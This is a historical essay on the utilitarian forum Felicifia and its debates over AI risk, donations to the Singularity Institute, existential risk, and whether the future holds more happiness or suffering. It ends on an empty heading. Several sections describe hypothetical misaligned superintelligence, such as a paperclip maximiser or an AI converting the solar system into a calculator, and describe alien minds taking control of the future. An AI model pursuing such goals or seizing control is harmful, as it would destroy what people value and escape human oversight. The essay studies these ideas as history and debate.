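# Felicifia discussions of AI risk, the Singularity and existential risk

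## What was Felicifia, and what ideas about the future did its users start from?

Felicifia was a small web forum, active from late 2006 to the mid-2010s, for utilitarians, people who judge an action by how much it adds to the well-being of everyone it affects. Its users wrote about charity, animal welfare and moral theory, and by 2007 they were also arguing about artificial intelligence and the long-run future of humanity. They asked whether to give money to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and set up for research on safe superintelligence. They disagreed over whether human survival would be good on balance. Some worried that advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, a kind of risk that later writers called an "s-risk".

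### The forum and its users

Seth Baum, an engineering student in Boston, published the first post on his personal blog, Felicifia, on 3 September 2006. According to the *Timeline of Felicifia*, the name comes from the "felicific calculus", the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. In December 2006 Baum moved to felicifia.com and opened the site to other writers. This first forum, "Old Felicifia", had gone quiet by August 2008, when Baum asked its users what to do with it.

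Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper launched a replacement at felicifia.org that autumn. In *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*, Carey (2012) recalled that he had just started medical school and had barely known what utilitarianism meant a year or two earlier. Cooper, who posted as Arepo, wanted a broad membership. In *Felicifia taglines* (2008), a thread from that November, Cooper proposed welcoming consequentialists of all kinds (people who judge actions by their outcomes) and letting those with utilitarian sympathies talk about whatever they liked. The new site had a subforum called "Utilitarian future" for AI, existential risk, life extension and the prospect of leaving the human body behind.

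Carey stepped down in October 2012, and Peter Hurford, then at Denison University, became the main administrator. Some discussion had already moved to Facebook. Hurford announced in October 2014 that the forum would accept no new users. The site later became unreliable and then unreachable. On 30 May 2020, Louis Francini announced a full, browsable copy of the second forum.

Brian Tomasik, who earlier wrote as Alan Dawrst, is the central figure in the debates about suffering. According to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik*, he was an active contributor for most of Felicifia's history, worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, in 2013. Carl Shulman argued on the old site in 2007 that AI with badly specified goals was the dominant existential risk. Jason Matheny posted there as "gaverick".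 Carey's farewell message thanks Jesper Östman and a user called DanielLC among the regulars. The pseudonymous Hedonic Treader joined in April 2011 and signed each post with a French surgeon's 1839 declaration that painless surgery was a chimera.

Felicifia's users had some influence beyond their numbers. EA Forum's *Felicifia*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, credits Felicifia with early discussion of several ideas the movement later adopted, including earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) and concern for wild animals.

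### What survives

The archive of Old Felicifia is incomplete. Volunteers put a partial copy online in 2012, but technical problems soon made it inaccessible, and the present archive, which has simplified formatting, dates from 2018 (Tomasik, 2018, *History of Old Felicifia*). Some of its pages contain only the opening post, so a 2007 argument that seems to have gone unanswered may have drawn replies that no longer exist.

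The second forum is much better preserved, though partly by luck. Tomasik (2012), in *Felicifia backups*, found that February that the Internet Archive held six captures of the site from 2011 and none from 2012. Carey made full backups of the forum and its wiki in April. Some material is still missing. For example, the stored page for the thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk* has the replies but not the opening essay they discuss, because Tomasik had moved it to a personal website.

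The posters were also few and self-selected. Carey's farewell names twenty regulars. On the stored pages, Tomasik's account shows 1,130 posts, Cooper's 1,065 and Carey's 682, compared with 342 for Hedonic Treader and 177 for Pablo Stafforini, another regular. A handful of people therefore shaped much of the discussion. Hurford remarked in 2012 that the utilitarians on Facebook seemed less concerned about animals and less keen on donating than those on Felicifia. The threads are a good record of which arguments these people made and when, but they are poor evidence of what utilitarians in general believed, and we cannot learn from them how many silent readers changed their minds.

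### Three ways of weighing happiness against suffering

Nearly everyone on the forum agreed that happiness and suffering are what matter, but they disagreed about how to weigh them. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, with equal amounts of each counting equally. Negative utilitarians think that only reducing suffering matters, or that it always takes priority. Negative-leaning utilitarians, who fall between the two, value happiness but think it takes a very large amount to outweigh intense suffering.

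An example shows how they differ. Suppose a button creates one day of agony for one person and 1,000 happy days for other people. The agony counts as 100 units of suffering, and each happy day counts as one unit of happiness. A classical utilitarian would press the button, because 1,000 − 100 leaves a net gain of 900 units. A negative-leaning utilitarian might hold that it takes 1,000 units of happiness to balance each unit of suffering, a figure the posters called an exchange rate. This person would refuse, because the agony now weighs as much as 100,000 happy days, but would press if the button created 200,000 of them. A negative utilitarian would refuse no matter how many happy days the button created.

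Tomasik could not settle between the last two positions. In the opening post of *Am I NLU or NU?*, Tomasik (2013) describes a negative-leaning utilitarian as a classical utilitarian who gives torture a very large but finite negative value, so some amount of happiness must be enough to make up for it. Yet Tomasik would not accept a day in hell in return for any number of days in heaven, and no finite exchange rate fits that refusal. Tomasik adds that the question has little practical importance. This is plausible for everyday choices, where someone with a very high exchange rate and someone with an infinite one will usually do the same thing. It is less obviously true of the far future, where there may be enough happiness to meet even a very high rate.

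It is also unclear what a stated exchange rate measures. *Utilitarian Exchange Rates*, an essay on Tomasik's site, imagines machines that deliver pure pleasure or pure pain. The pain may seem as bad as before, while the pleasure seems much less good. The essay raises two possible explanations. People may credit happy lives with value that comes from friendship or achievement, or they may fail to imagine how good the pure pleasure would be. These explanations point to different rates.

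### Small probabilities, large numbers

The posters also compared outcomes by multiplying each one's value by its probability, even when the probability was tiny. Tomasik, still writing as Dawrst, explained this method using the example of insects in *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), an interview with the blog Hoover Hog published the day after Tomasik registered on the new forum. About 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any time. If the chance that insects can suffer were only one in a million, the expected number of sufferers would be 10¹², more than a hundred times the human population. Tomasik's own estimate of the chance was closer to one in five.

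Tomasik applied the same reasoning to the Singularity, the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Tomasik was sceptical, since many intelligent people doubted that the technologies were feasible and some enthusiasts seemed to look to the idea for hope, as others look to religion. But Tomasik also reported, without disputing it, the reply that an unlikely event with enormous consequences can still have a huge expected value. In the interview, Tomasik reasoned the same way about simulated minds. Tomasik thought it far from obvious that a computer could be conscious, but gave the idea some probability and so took the prospect of simulated torture seriously.

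One could therefore join these debates without expecting a Singularity. But conclusions then depend on the smallest probability a person is willing to assign, and usually no evidence fixes that number to within a factor of a thousand. Tomasik accepted this consequence. When asked about "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening or promising something unimaginably vast, he answered that one should hand over five dollars if a sound calculation favoured it.

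### Existential risk

The forum took its vocabulary for the far future largely from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

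The second half of this definition makes existential risk wider than extinction risk. Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster:

- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden catastrophe.
- In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of beings with greatly enhanced abilities and lifespans.
- In a "shriek", a posthuman society does arise but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
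- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps them only to a minuscule degree.

People could live through a crunch for a very long time, perhaps even comfortably. Permanent stagnation would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style empire as an "endurable" risk because humanity would recover from it. Later philosophers have found existential catastrophe harder to define. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches, of which human extinction is only one.

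Bostrom lists AI among the bangs, as "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, its makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The Felicifia threads used a similar example, the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that uses all available resources to make paperclips. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, but offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. Shulman's 2007 post made a stronger claim by putting AI first.

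### The "Astronomical Waste" argument

The most influential case for caring about existential risk came a year later. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) observes that stars are now burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. It estimates how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay in colonising space, counting only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

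For the larger estimate, Bostrom assumed that computers could run human minds. A computing structure built around one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. He also gave a more cautious estimate for people who doubt that simulated minds are possible.

| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
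| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row is based on a life of roughly a century, or about three billion seconds. Dividing 10³⁸ by that gives 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹. Several inputs are guesses about technology nobody has built, but the argument does not depend on them much, because the cautious figure of ten trillion lives per second is enough to support it.

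Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed in developing technology, even though delaying space colonisation means fewer lives. Let *p* be the probability that colonisation ever happens, *T* the number of years it could last, and *d* the delay before it starts. The expected number of lives is then proportional to *p* × (*T* − *d*). Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause or prevent would last years or decades, so *d* hardly matters beside *T*. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.01 × *T*, and if *T* is a billion years, this is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians, "maximise expected utility" reduces in practice to "minimise existential risk".

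The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom compared this with a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will in fact come to exist. On this view, extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on the scale of world poverty but not one that outweighs every other concern. Speed regains some of its importance if some people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy a colonised universe, because they could die of old age if caution delays colonisation.

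Bostrom also explicitly assumed that the potential lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that most present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could probably secure at least minimally good conditions. But it might not do so. The estimate also counts only human lives, not any animals or other minds that such a civilisation might create. And a future that a classical utilitarian would call good might seem bad to someone who thinks it takes 1,000 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering. If the average value of a future life turned out to be negative, the same multiplication by 10²⁹ would make colonisation a catastrophe and each second of delay a benefit. Felicifia's users came to disagree openly about whether future lives would be worth living.

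## Should a utilitarian give money to the Singularity Institute?

"Astronomical Waste" left open which existential risk to work on and whom to fund. Shulman answered the first question on Old Felicifia in 2007. Tomasik, who had his own money to donate, took up the second on the new forum in 2009.

### Shulman's argument and Matheny's reply

In a June 2007 comment, Shulman wrote that after years of studying existential risks, he had concluded that AI with inadequately specified goals was the dominant one. He argued that people would keep trying to build AI, and that faster computers, better neuroscience and enhanced human intelligence would make success more likely. An AI able to redesign and copy itself could determine the future of life from Earth. Unless its programmers had first solved extremely hard problems in philosophy and computer science, it might pursue a badly defined objective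 and destroy everything of value in the part of the universe that events on Earth can ever affect.

Shulman then compared this with good conventional causes, such as vaccines and the Green Revolution research that raised crop yields. He put the stakes of AI many orders of magnitude higher, and thought an AI disaster much more likely than an asteroid strike. So he argued that even a utilitarian who began with a very low estimate of the chance of AI in the coming decades should put significant effort into learning about it. Anyone who thinks the mind is purely physical must grant that AI is possible, he added, because the human brain already exists. He planned to study the subject, raise his earning power so he could give away most of a large income, and work out how best to spend resources on the problem.

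The advice to study AI is easier to defend than the ranking. Reading about AI takes little time, and a small chance of finding a much better use for a lifetime's donations can justify it. The case for donating also assumes that the money would change the outcome, and Shulman gave no estimate of whether it would. He supported the ranking mainly with two articles by Yudkowsky and his own assurance that the topic was worth studying.

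Matheny was inclined to agree but asked for a more rigorous discussion. He had read Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk and several of his essays, but the people he forwarded them to were unimpressed by their informality. Shulman pointed him to Bostrom's work, and to the futurist Ray Kurzweil for information on computing power and brain imaging. Kurzweil's material is about whether AI is feasible, but Matheny had asked about the danger.

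It took the Institute's circle some years to produce what Matheny wanted. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates Shulman's first formal papers to 2009. In 2010, Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and colleagues set out the case in an academic format in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines smart enough to improve themselves would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Even Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, and had to construct one himself.

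### Tomasik's donation

Tomasik (2009) opened the thread *Charities* on 5 July to ask where he should give at least $15,000 a year. He compared three options and offered numbers for two of them. He estimated that Vegan Outreach, which distributes leaflets about factory farming, prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters per dollar. He thought a campaign to bring chickens under the US humane slaughter law might do better. Americans killed about nine billion chickens a year, so the change would affect roughly 200 billion birds over 20 years. If it made slaughter a quarter less painful, that would be equivalent to preventing 50 billion slaughters. If $10 million raised the campaign's chance of success by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent the equivalent of 2,500 slaughters.

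Tomasik had no such figure for the Singularity Institute. He supported "friendly AI", its term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity, but he did not know what research his money would pay for or whether that research would happen without it. Private emails persuaded him, and on 19 July he reported that he was leaning towards the Institute. He also opened a new thread to ask why it was not the best charity for someone maximising expected value. By 15 August he had made a commitment.

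He based his case in the new thread on the value of research, because a small improvement in our understanding might completely change which actions look best. Tomasik had experienced this when he realised that animals can feel pain. If we discovered that some other kind of entity could suffer, and that it greatly outnumbered the beings we already care about, preventing its suffering might become the most important thing to do. Progress on unsettled problems such as the nature of consciousness or how to act in an infinite universe might change our priorities too. Humans might also one day affect far more sentient beings than will ever live on Earth, so a mistake about these questions could have enormous consequences.

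Tomasik explains in *My Donations Past and Present* that he earmarked his 2009 gift for a topic more focused on suffering than the Institute's work would otherwise have been. He arranged a project for utilitarians who wanted to prevent massive amounts of suffering, possibly beyond our light cone. The project appears to have been a paper on "acausal trade", the idea that agents who can never communicate might still cooperate if each can predict what the other would do. His employer matched donations up to $12,000 a year, which doubled the sum. Earmarking gave him a better answer to his question about what would happen without his gift, since the Institute was less likely to pay for this topic itself.

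Tomasik's main worry was that a "friendly" AI might absorb the belief that nature is good in itself and that life should spread, or might give too little thought to animals. It could then fill the universe, or even new universes, with wild animals, many of which would suffer. Better decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) would not help if people used it to pursue the wrong goals, and could make things worse. He therefore asked when it would be better to promote concern for animals directly than to support AI that was friendly to humans. He still judged the Institute a good choice, partly because several of its members leaned strongly towards utilitarianism and so shared far more of his outlook than the general public did.

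He also listed several objections: the Singularity might be highly improbable, the Institute might have minuscule influence on it, and friendly AI might be a utilitarian "pipe dream". Tomasik agreed with all of them but thought the vast consequences of success outweighed them.

Cooper was unpersuaded, and argued in the first thread that errors in "fudged numbers" build up quickly and can hide whatever the calculation leaves out. Cooper doubted even Vegan Outreach's figures, because a student who gave up meat after taking a leaflet might have been about to give it up anyway. Tomasik thought his estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, and Cooper thought the error could easily be larger. Yet Cooper considered Vegan Outreach "virtually transparent" compared with the Institute and warned against being too credulous about "Pascal's button causes". Another Felicifia user defended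 the Institute, saying that most of its published plans looked more practical than its reputation suggested. The user added that seeming absurd was weak evidence, because most people would find Felicifia's own projects absurd too.

### How the calculation works

An example with invented numbers shows what Tomasik and Cooper were disagreeing about. Suppose a donor has $10,000, and a reliable health charity would use it to produce 1,000 years of healthy life. The Institute's project has a tiny probability, *p*, of changing how the far future goes. If it does, there is a probability *q* that the change is for the better, adding 10²⁰ years of good life, and otherwise it does an equal amount of harm. The expected value of the donation is then:

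*p* × 10²⁰ × (*q* − (1 − *q*)) = *p* × 10²⁰ × (2*q* − 1)

| Chance that the donation changes the future (*p*) | Change certain to be good (*q* = 1) | 60% likely to be good | 40% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 100,000,000 | 20,000,000 | −20,000,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 1,000 | 200 | −200 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The health charity's figure is 1,000 in every case. If the change is certain to be good, the Institute's figure is 100,000 times the charity's when *p* is one in a trillion, equal to it when *p* is 10⁻¹⁷, and one-thousandth of it when *p* is 10⁻²⁰. A donor would struggle to say which of these probabilities is right, because they all feel extremely small.

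The sign of the effect matters as much. Lowering *q* from 60% to 40% turns a huge expected benefit into an equally huge expected harm, and at 50% the donation has no expected value, whatever *p* is. If *q* is below 50%, greater influence makes the expected result worse. Tomasik's worry about wild animals also suggests that the good and bad outcomes might differ in size. If the bad outcome were four times as large as the good one, the donor would need to be more than 80% confident that the change would be good before giving.

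This helps to explain why Tomasik earmarked his donation. Later donors might learn from research into how AI could affect suffering whether they were helping or doing harm, and the research could be useful even to someone who had no idea whether the Institute's main work was beneficial. *My Donations Past and Present* records that by 2010 Tomasik feared the Institute might be doing net harm and gave elsewhere, though he later returned to a favourable view.

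Supporters tried to estimate the value of a donation. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute, suggested that each dollar would save about eight present-day lives, a figure she called very crude, plus far more potential future lives. One reader calculated that this was at least 1,500 times better than GiveWell's best life-saving charities. Such an estimate requires a guess at *p* and assumes that the Institute's work reduces the risk.

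### The trouble with tiny probabilities

A critic who rejects Salamon's estimate may still find it hard to escape the conclusion. In *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, the LessWrong user multifoliaterose imagines an advocate who claims that a billion-dollar project would cut existential risk by one part in 100,000. If an existential catastrophe would destroy 10²⁵ years of healthy life, the project saves 10²⁰ years in expectation, or 10¹¹ per dollar, which is ten billion times better than the best health programmes in poor countries. The critic says the model is wrong, and the advocate asks whether there is at least a one-in-100,000 chance that it is right. If the critic agrees, the project is still 100,000 times better than the health programmes.

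Multifoliaterose's main objection is that people could use the same reasoning to support many projects, some directly opposed. The example comes from the writing of Tomasik, who saw a small chance that our descendants would create infinitely many universes in a laboratory, and thought this would be infinitely bad because so many of the creatures in them would suffer. By the advocate's reasoning, everyone should work on laboratory universes instead of AI. Those who expect the creatures to be happy should promote such universes, and those who agree with Tomasik should try to prevent them.

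Multifoliaterose also answers the objection that donors should still fund friendly AI because it would be the best judge of whether to create universes. An AI sympathetic to human values, Multifoliaterose argues, might not be utilitarian, and might create the universes because some people found the idea exciting. Someone who feared that outcome could even have a reason to increase existential risk. The example shows that donors cannot decide where to give from a huge payoff alone, though it does not disprove the case for the Institute. They also need some evidence that one speculative project deserves a higher probability than its rivals, and that its effects are more likely to be good than bad.

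### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, thought the Institute had not supplied that evidence. Several readers had asked for his opinion, and he gave it in June 2010 in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor. He admitted that he knew the topic only from two blogs and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

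Karnofsky explained in the comments that he agreed that, for someone who values total utility, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk would do more good than the best charity for people alive today. But he saw an "enormous gulf" between that claim and the conclusion that existential-risk charities were the best ones to support. None of the proposals he had heard seemed to have a meaningful effect on the odds of survival. It also bothered him that the arguments would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the specific plan or the people carrying it out. He preferred projects with tangible results in the short or medium term, because those results could show that the projects' supporters were wrong.

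Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who co-founded an early student giving group at Rutgers, replied by comparing this to voting. A single vote in some swing states has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but nobody regards voting in an important election as falling for Pascal's mugging. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, even counting only people who already exist. He argued that a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that cut, equivalent to reducing the risk by one in a billion, should not count as a mugging either. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could reduce the risk by that much. *A Response to Matthews on AI Risk* makes a similar comparison with campaign volunteers, whose chance of swinging a presidential election it puts between one in 100,000 and one in ten million.

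Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He used "mugging" for a case where he had no sense of the probability, except that the outcome seemed very unlikely. Beckstead replied that one can be confident that a probability exceeds some minimum without knowing its exact value. He could not say how likely the copper market was to boom in 30 years, but he would put the probability above one in a thousand.

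Beckstead's reply is more convincing about the danger of AI than about the value of a donation. We may be confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above one in a million and still be unable to set a minimum for the difference that $10,000 to one organisation would make. Voters can use election statistics to estimate the effect of one vote, but the Institute had nothing comparable. Voters also usually know which candidate they want to help, while donors could be less sure that their money would reduce the risk. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk caused the end of life instead. However, Karnofsky seems to go too far in refusing to set any minimum for the Institute's chance of success. He accepted that anyone who was confident that it was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

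The following February GiveWell held a longer exchange with the Institute, which Open Philanthropy (2011) published. GiveWell's side agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that building a friendly one first would be astronomically beneficial, but the two sides disagreed over whether the Institute's specific work would help. GiveWell's representative noted that many impressive people spoke at the Institute's events, but few endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. Karnofsky reaffirmed his 2010 position in January 2012. He added that the Institute had first implied it had no room for more funding, then said it had room but didn't spell out how it would use the money. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the Institute's executive director defended it as a place to donate. Karnofsky thought the Institute's leaders considered it enough to show that AI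 risk was overwhelmingly important and that they compared well with other groups working on it. He wanted evidence that giving them money was better than spending it on something else entirely.

Tomasik (2010), in *GiveWell survey*, partly answered the demand for tangible results. He said he cared a great deal about demonstrable impact for the kinds of charity GiveWell usually studied, but thought that the best causes might not allow it. This is a fair point about research, where the most valuable result may not be measurable for decades. But without demonstrable impact, donors lose the usual way of finding out that a project has failed. Karnofsky had the stronger case against an unrestricted gift to the Institute in 2010. Tomasik's earmarked gift was easier to justify, because he could at least check whether anyone wrote the paper.

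### Was effective altruism about AI from the start?

Felicifia's arguments about the Institute later became evidence in a dispute over the history of effective altruism, the movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that AI and existential risk were central to the movement from the beginning. She rejects the common account that it began with malaria nets and other aid to the global poor, then drifted towards AI under the influence of Silicon Valley money. In her account, leaders presented global poverty to the public and new recruits, while the core community discussed the more radical agenda on its own forums. She describes Shulman's comment, which she dates to 4 June 2007, as "virtually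 identical" to the movement's present programme of longtermism, which gives priority to the long-run future.

Her best evidence concerns the people involved. Toby Ord informally launched Giving What We Can, one of the movement's two founding organisations, on Felicifia in 2007. He was then working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and had collaborated with Bostrom since 2004. Matheny, who Ord says introduced him to measures of cost-effectiveness in global health, was already arguing in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations. Another founder, William MacAskill, wrote in 2012 that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals and were often convinced later by arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman's companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), quotes a 2002 appeal in which the Singularity Institute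 asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The Institute was using the language of cost-effective giving five years before GiveWell existed.

This refutes the claim that effective altruists discovered AI risk only after the technology billionaires arrived. Several of the movement's founders and early thinkers knew the argument well and took it seriously. It is weaker evidence of what the movement as a whole was about. Gleiberman analysed 4,836 documents, 106 of them from Felicifia, and prioritised posts by leaders and core members. That is a reasonable way to study what leaders thought, but it cannot show how common their views were. She acknowledges that effective altruists disagreed among themselves and does not doubt that they sincerely believed they were doing good.

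The disagreements on Felicifia also complicate her account. Cooper found Vegan Outreach a more convincing cause than the Institute, and Tomasik chose the Institute only after weighing it against animal charities. Karnofsky is a bigger problem for her account, because he co-founded the movement's other original organisation and publicly declined to recommend the Institute in 2010 and again in 2012. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, had made AI safety a priority. His record looks more like a change of mind than a long-held agenda kept from the public.

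Forum posts can show that someone held a view by a certain date and who was talking to whom. Shulman's comment shows both, and it shows that the case for AI as a utilitarian priority was already well developed in 2007. A historian would need membership surveys and donation records to learn whether most early members shared that view. Leaders' outreach plans would be better evidence of whether they deliberately used poverty to recruit people for AI work. MacAskill's 2012 remark shows that he knew people often moved from one cause to the other and approved of it, but they could have moved simply because the arguments persuaded them.

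## Would human survival bring more happiness or more suffering?

People who donated to reduce existential risk assumed that the future they hoped to save would be worth having. Bostrom had called this a weak assumption. Hedonic Treader (2011) argued in *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?* that it was too important to leave unexamined.

### The April 2011 thread

Hedonic Treader had read an estimate that colonising space could add about 10⁴¹ years of life. The minds living those years might be free from suffering by design, or might include 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ torture victims. Hedonic Treader asked if they would all be able to choose whether to go on existing, and if many would desperately wish that nobody had created them. Hedonic Treader agreed with Bostrom that the size of the future made it more important than any local question, but thought Bostrom and others had moved too easily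 from "life is probably generally worth living" to the conclusion that creating all these beings would be good.

Hedonic Treader thought that a negative utilitarian should generally welcome an increase in existential risk, because even a slightly lower chance of colonisation greatly reduces the expected number of future beings, some of whom would suffer. Hedonic Treader acknowledged that some catastrophes could increase suffering on Earth. For a classical utilitarian, the answer depended on how good the future lives would be.

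Jesper Östman replied that even a negative utilitarian might want humanity to spread, because there could be astronomical numbers of suffering creatures on other planets, probably without space travel, and colonisers who suffered little themselves might relieve them. Hedonic Treader cited a paper's argument that Earth's climate cycles are unusually slow, so planets with as much biodiversity are probably very rare. Östman cut the expected benefit by a factor of 100,000 but thought it might still be large. That discount is right only if complex life needs a climate as stable as Earth's, which the paper suggested but could not establish from one inhabited planet.

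Tomasik pointed out that suffering would continue on Earth without us. Wild animals might live here for another two billion years, and humans reduce their numbers by destroying habitat. He argued that if we ignore space, human survival could well reduce suffering. The case for preferring extinction therefore rests on what humans would do beyond Earth.

Carey, a classical utilitarian, asked whether people are happy and make others happy on balance, and whether they will get better at it. He was undecided about the present but thought humans would more likely than not become more ethical, so he wanted to reduce existential risk. In a later thread he cited Steven Pinker's history of declining violence, which is evidence for his view but mostly covers how people treat one another. Another user, Daniel Dorado, looked at what technology had done to farmed animals and put the odds of a worse universe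 at 75%, a figure Dorado called "wildly intuitive".

DanielLC argued that people are unlikely to build a society that makes them miserable when they have the power to do otherwise. DanielLC also doubted that they would waste scarce energy on wild animals, though they might give some animals lives not worth living. The first argument is a good reason to expect that the people in charge will be fairly happy. It gives much less reason to expect the same of beings who have no power over how they live, and those beings could be far more numerous.

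### Tomasik's first numbers

The subject came up again in February 2012, when Ruairi (2012) asked the regulars for probabilities in *should we be optimistic or pessimistic about the future?* Tomasik offered some for others to criticise, but said he had not thought about the question enough to have good ones.

| Outcome if humans survive and become posthuman | Tomasik's probability |
|---|---|
| Vastly more happiness than suffering | 17% |
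| Somewhat more happiness | 5% |
| About the same amount of each | 25% |
| Somewhat more suffering | 40% |
| Vastly more suffering than happiness | 13% |

Tomasik's estimates imply a 53% chance that suffering would exceed happiness and a 22% chance of the reverse. But the expected value depends mostly on the extreme outcomes, and he thought the very good one more likely than the very bad one. If a vast surplus of either kind has size *V* and a modest surplus has size *s*, the expected balance is 0.17*V* + 0.05*s* − 0.40*s* − 0.13*V*, or 0.04*V* − 0.35*s*. This is positive if *V* is more than about nine times *s*, which the word "vastly" suggests it is. A classical utilitarian who accepted these figures should therefore have favoured survival.

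Tomasik himself doubted that survival had positive expected value, "especially from my negative-utilitarian-leaning standpoint". That standpoint matters because it gives extra weight only to the bad outcomes. But moral theory alone does not settle the matter. Hedonic Treader was surprised that David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, had recently recommended spending money to reduce existential risk. Hedonic Treader concluded that Pearce either was very confident that humanity would end suffering or was not reasoning as a negative utilitarian.

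### Shulman's case for symmetry

In December 2012, Tomasik criticised people who worked to reduce extinction risk for assuming that surviving humans would control the future. He thought minds with values alien to ours were more likely to gain control through competition. He also rejected the hope that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. He argued that intelligence does not guarantee compassion, since many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and still eat meat. He was also unsure that human control would help, because humans might be more inclined than other minds to simulate creatures like themselves.

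Shulman posted a long rebuttal two days later. He had already made part of the case for optimism that March, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012). He imagined computing hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy, and other hardware built to do the same for pain. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the essay with naming the first "hedonium" and the second "dolorium". By default, Shulman expected a joule to yield equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

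Many people feel that the worst pains are much stronger than the best pleasures. If that imbalance were inherent to minds, a future that devoted equal resources to pain and pleasure would be terrible. But natural selection may have produced it. A single injury can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while no single meal or mating helps it nearly as much. An animal that could easily trigger its own pleasure would also neglect everything else, whereas no animal looks for ways to hurt itself. Engineers designing new minds would not face these constraints and might create pleasures far more intense than any we know. The balance would then depend on how much happiness and suffering the future's inhabitants chose to create, and more people want to create happiness than agony.

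Knutsson (2017) objected that nobody has defined units of pleasure and pain. He compared Shulman's question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which we cannot answer until we know what counts as one unit of each. Shulman had written that the symmetry seemed to hold if we use data such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson replied that counting neurons helps only after we have identified equal quantities of pleasure and pain. He added that pain-producing hardware might be cheaper or easier to build, even if it used the same energy to run.

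The disagreement also concerns what pleasure is. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses an Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If so, the worst agony has no positive counterpart. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* gives an example on the other side, a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 exactly offsets one of 0.3. But nothing in the program's code makes 0.5 the neutral point.

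Shulman's symmetry is a sensible default assumption when we know nothing about the minds in question, but it is not a finding about them. Knutsson's objection is serious, but it also weakens the pessimists' position. If we can't compare quantities of pleasure and pain, we can't say that the future will contain more suffering than happiness.

Tomasik answered Shulman's rebuttal the same day. He conceded that it had raised his probability that the future would be good on balance by the standards of utilitarians who minded extreme pain less than he did. But he wrote that most of Shulman's points did not affect negative or negative-leaning utilitarians. He would need thousands of years of happy life to agree to one minute of burning at the stake, and he did not expect the future to contain happiness and suffering in anything like that proportion. He thought that, given current knowledge, the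 expected amounts were probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

### How an exchange rate can reverse the answer

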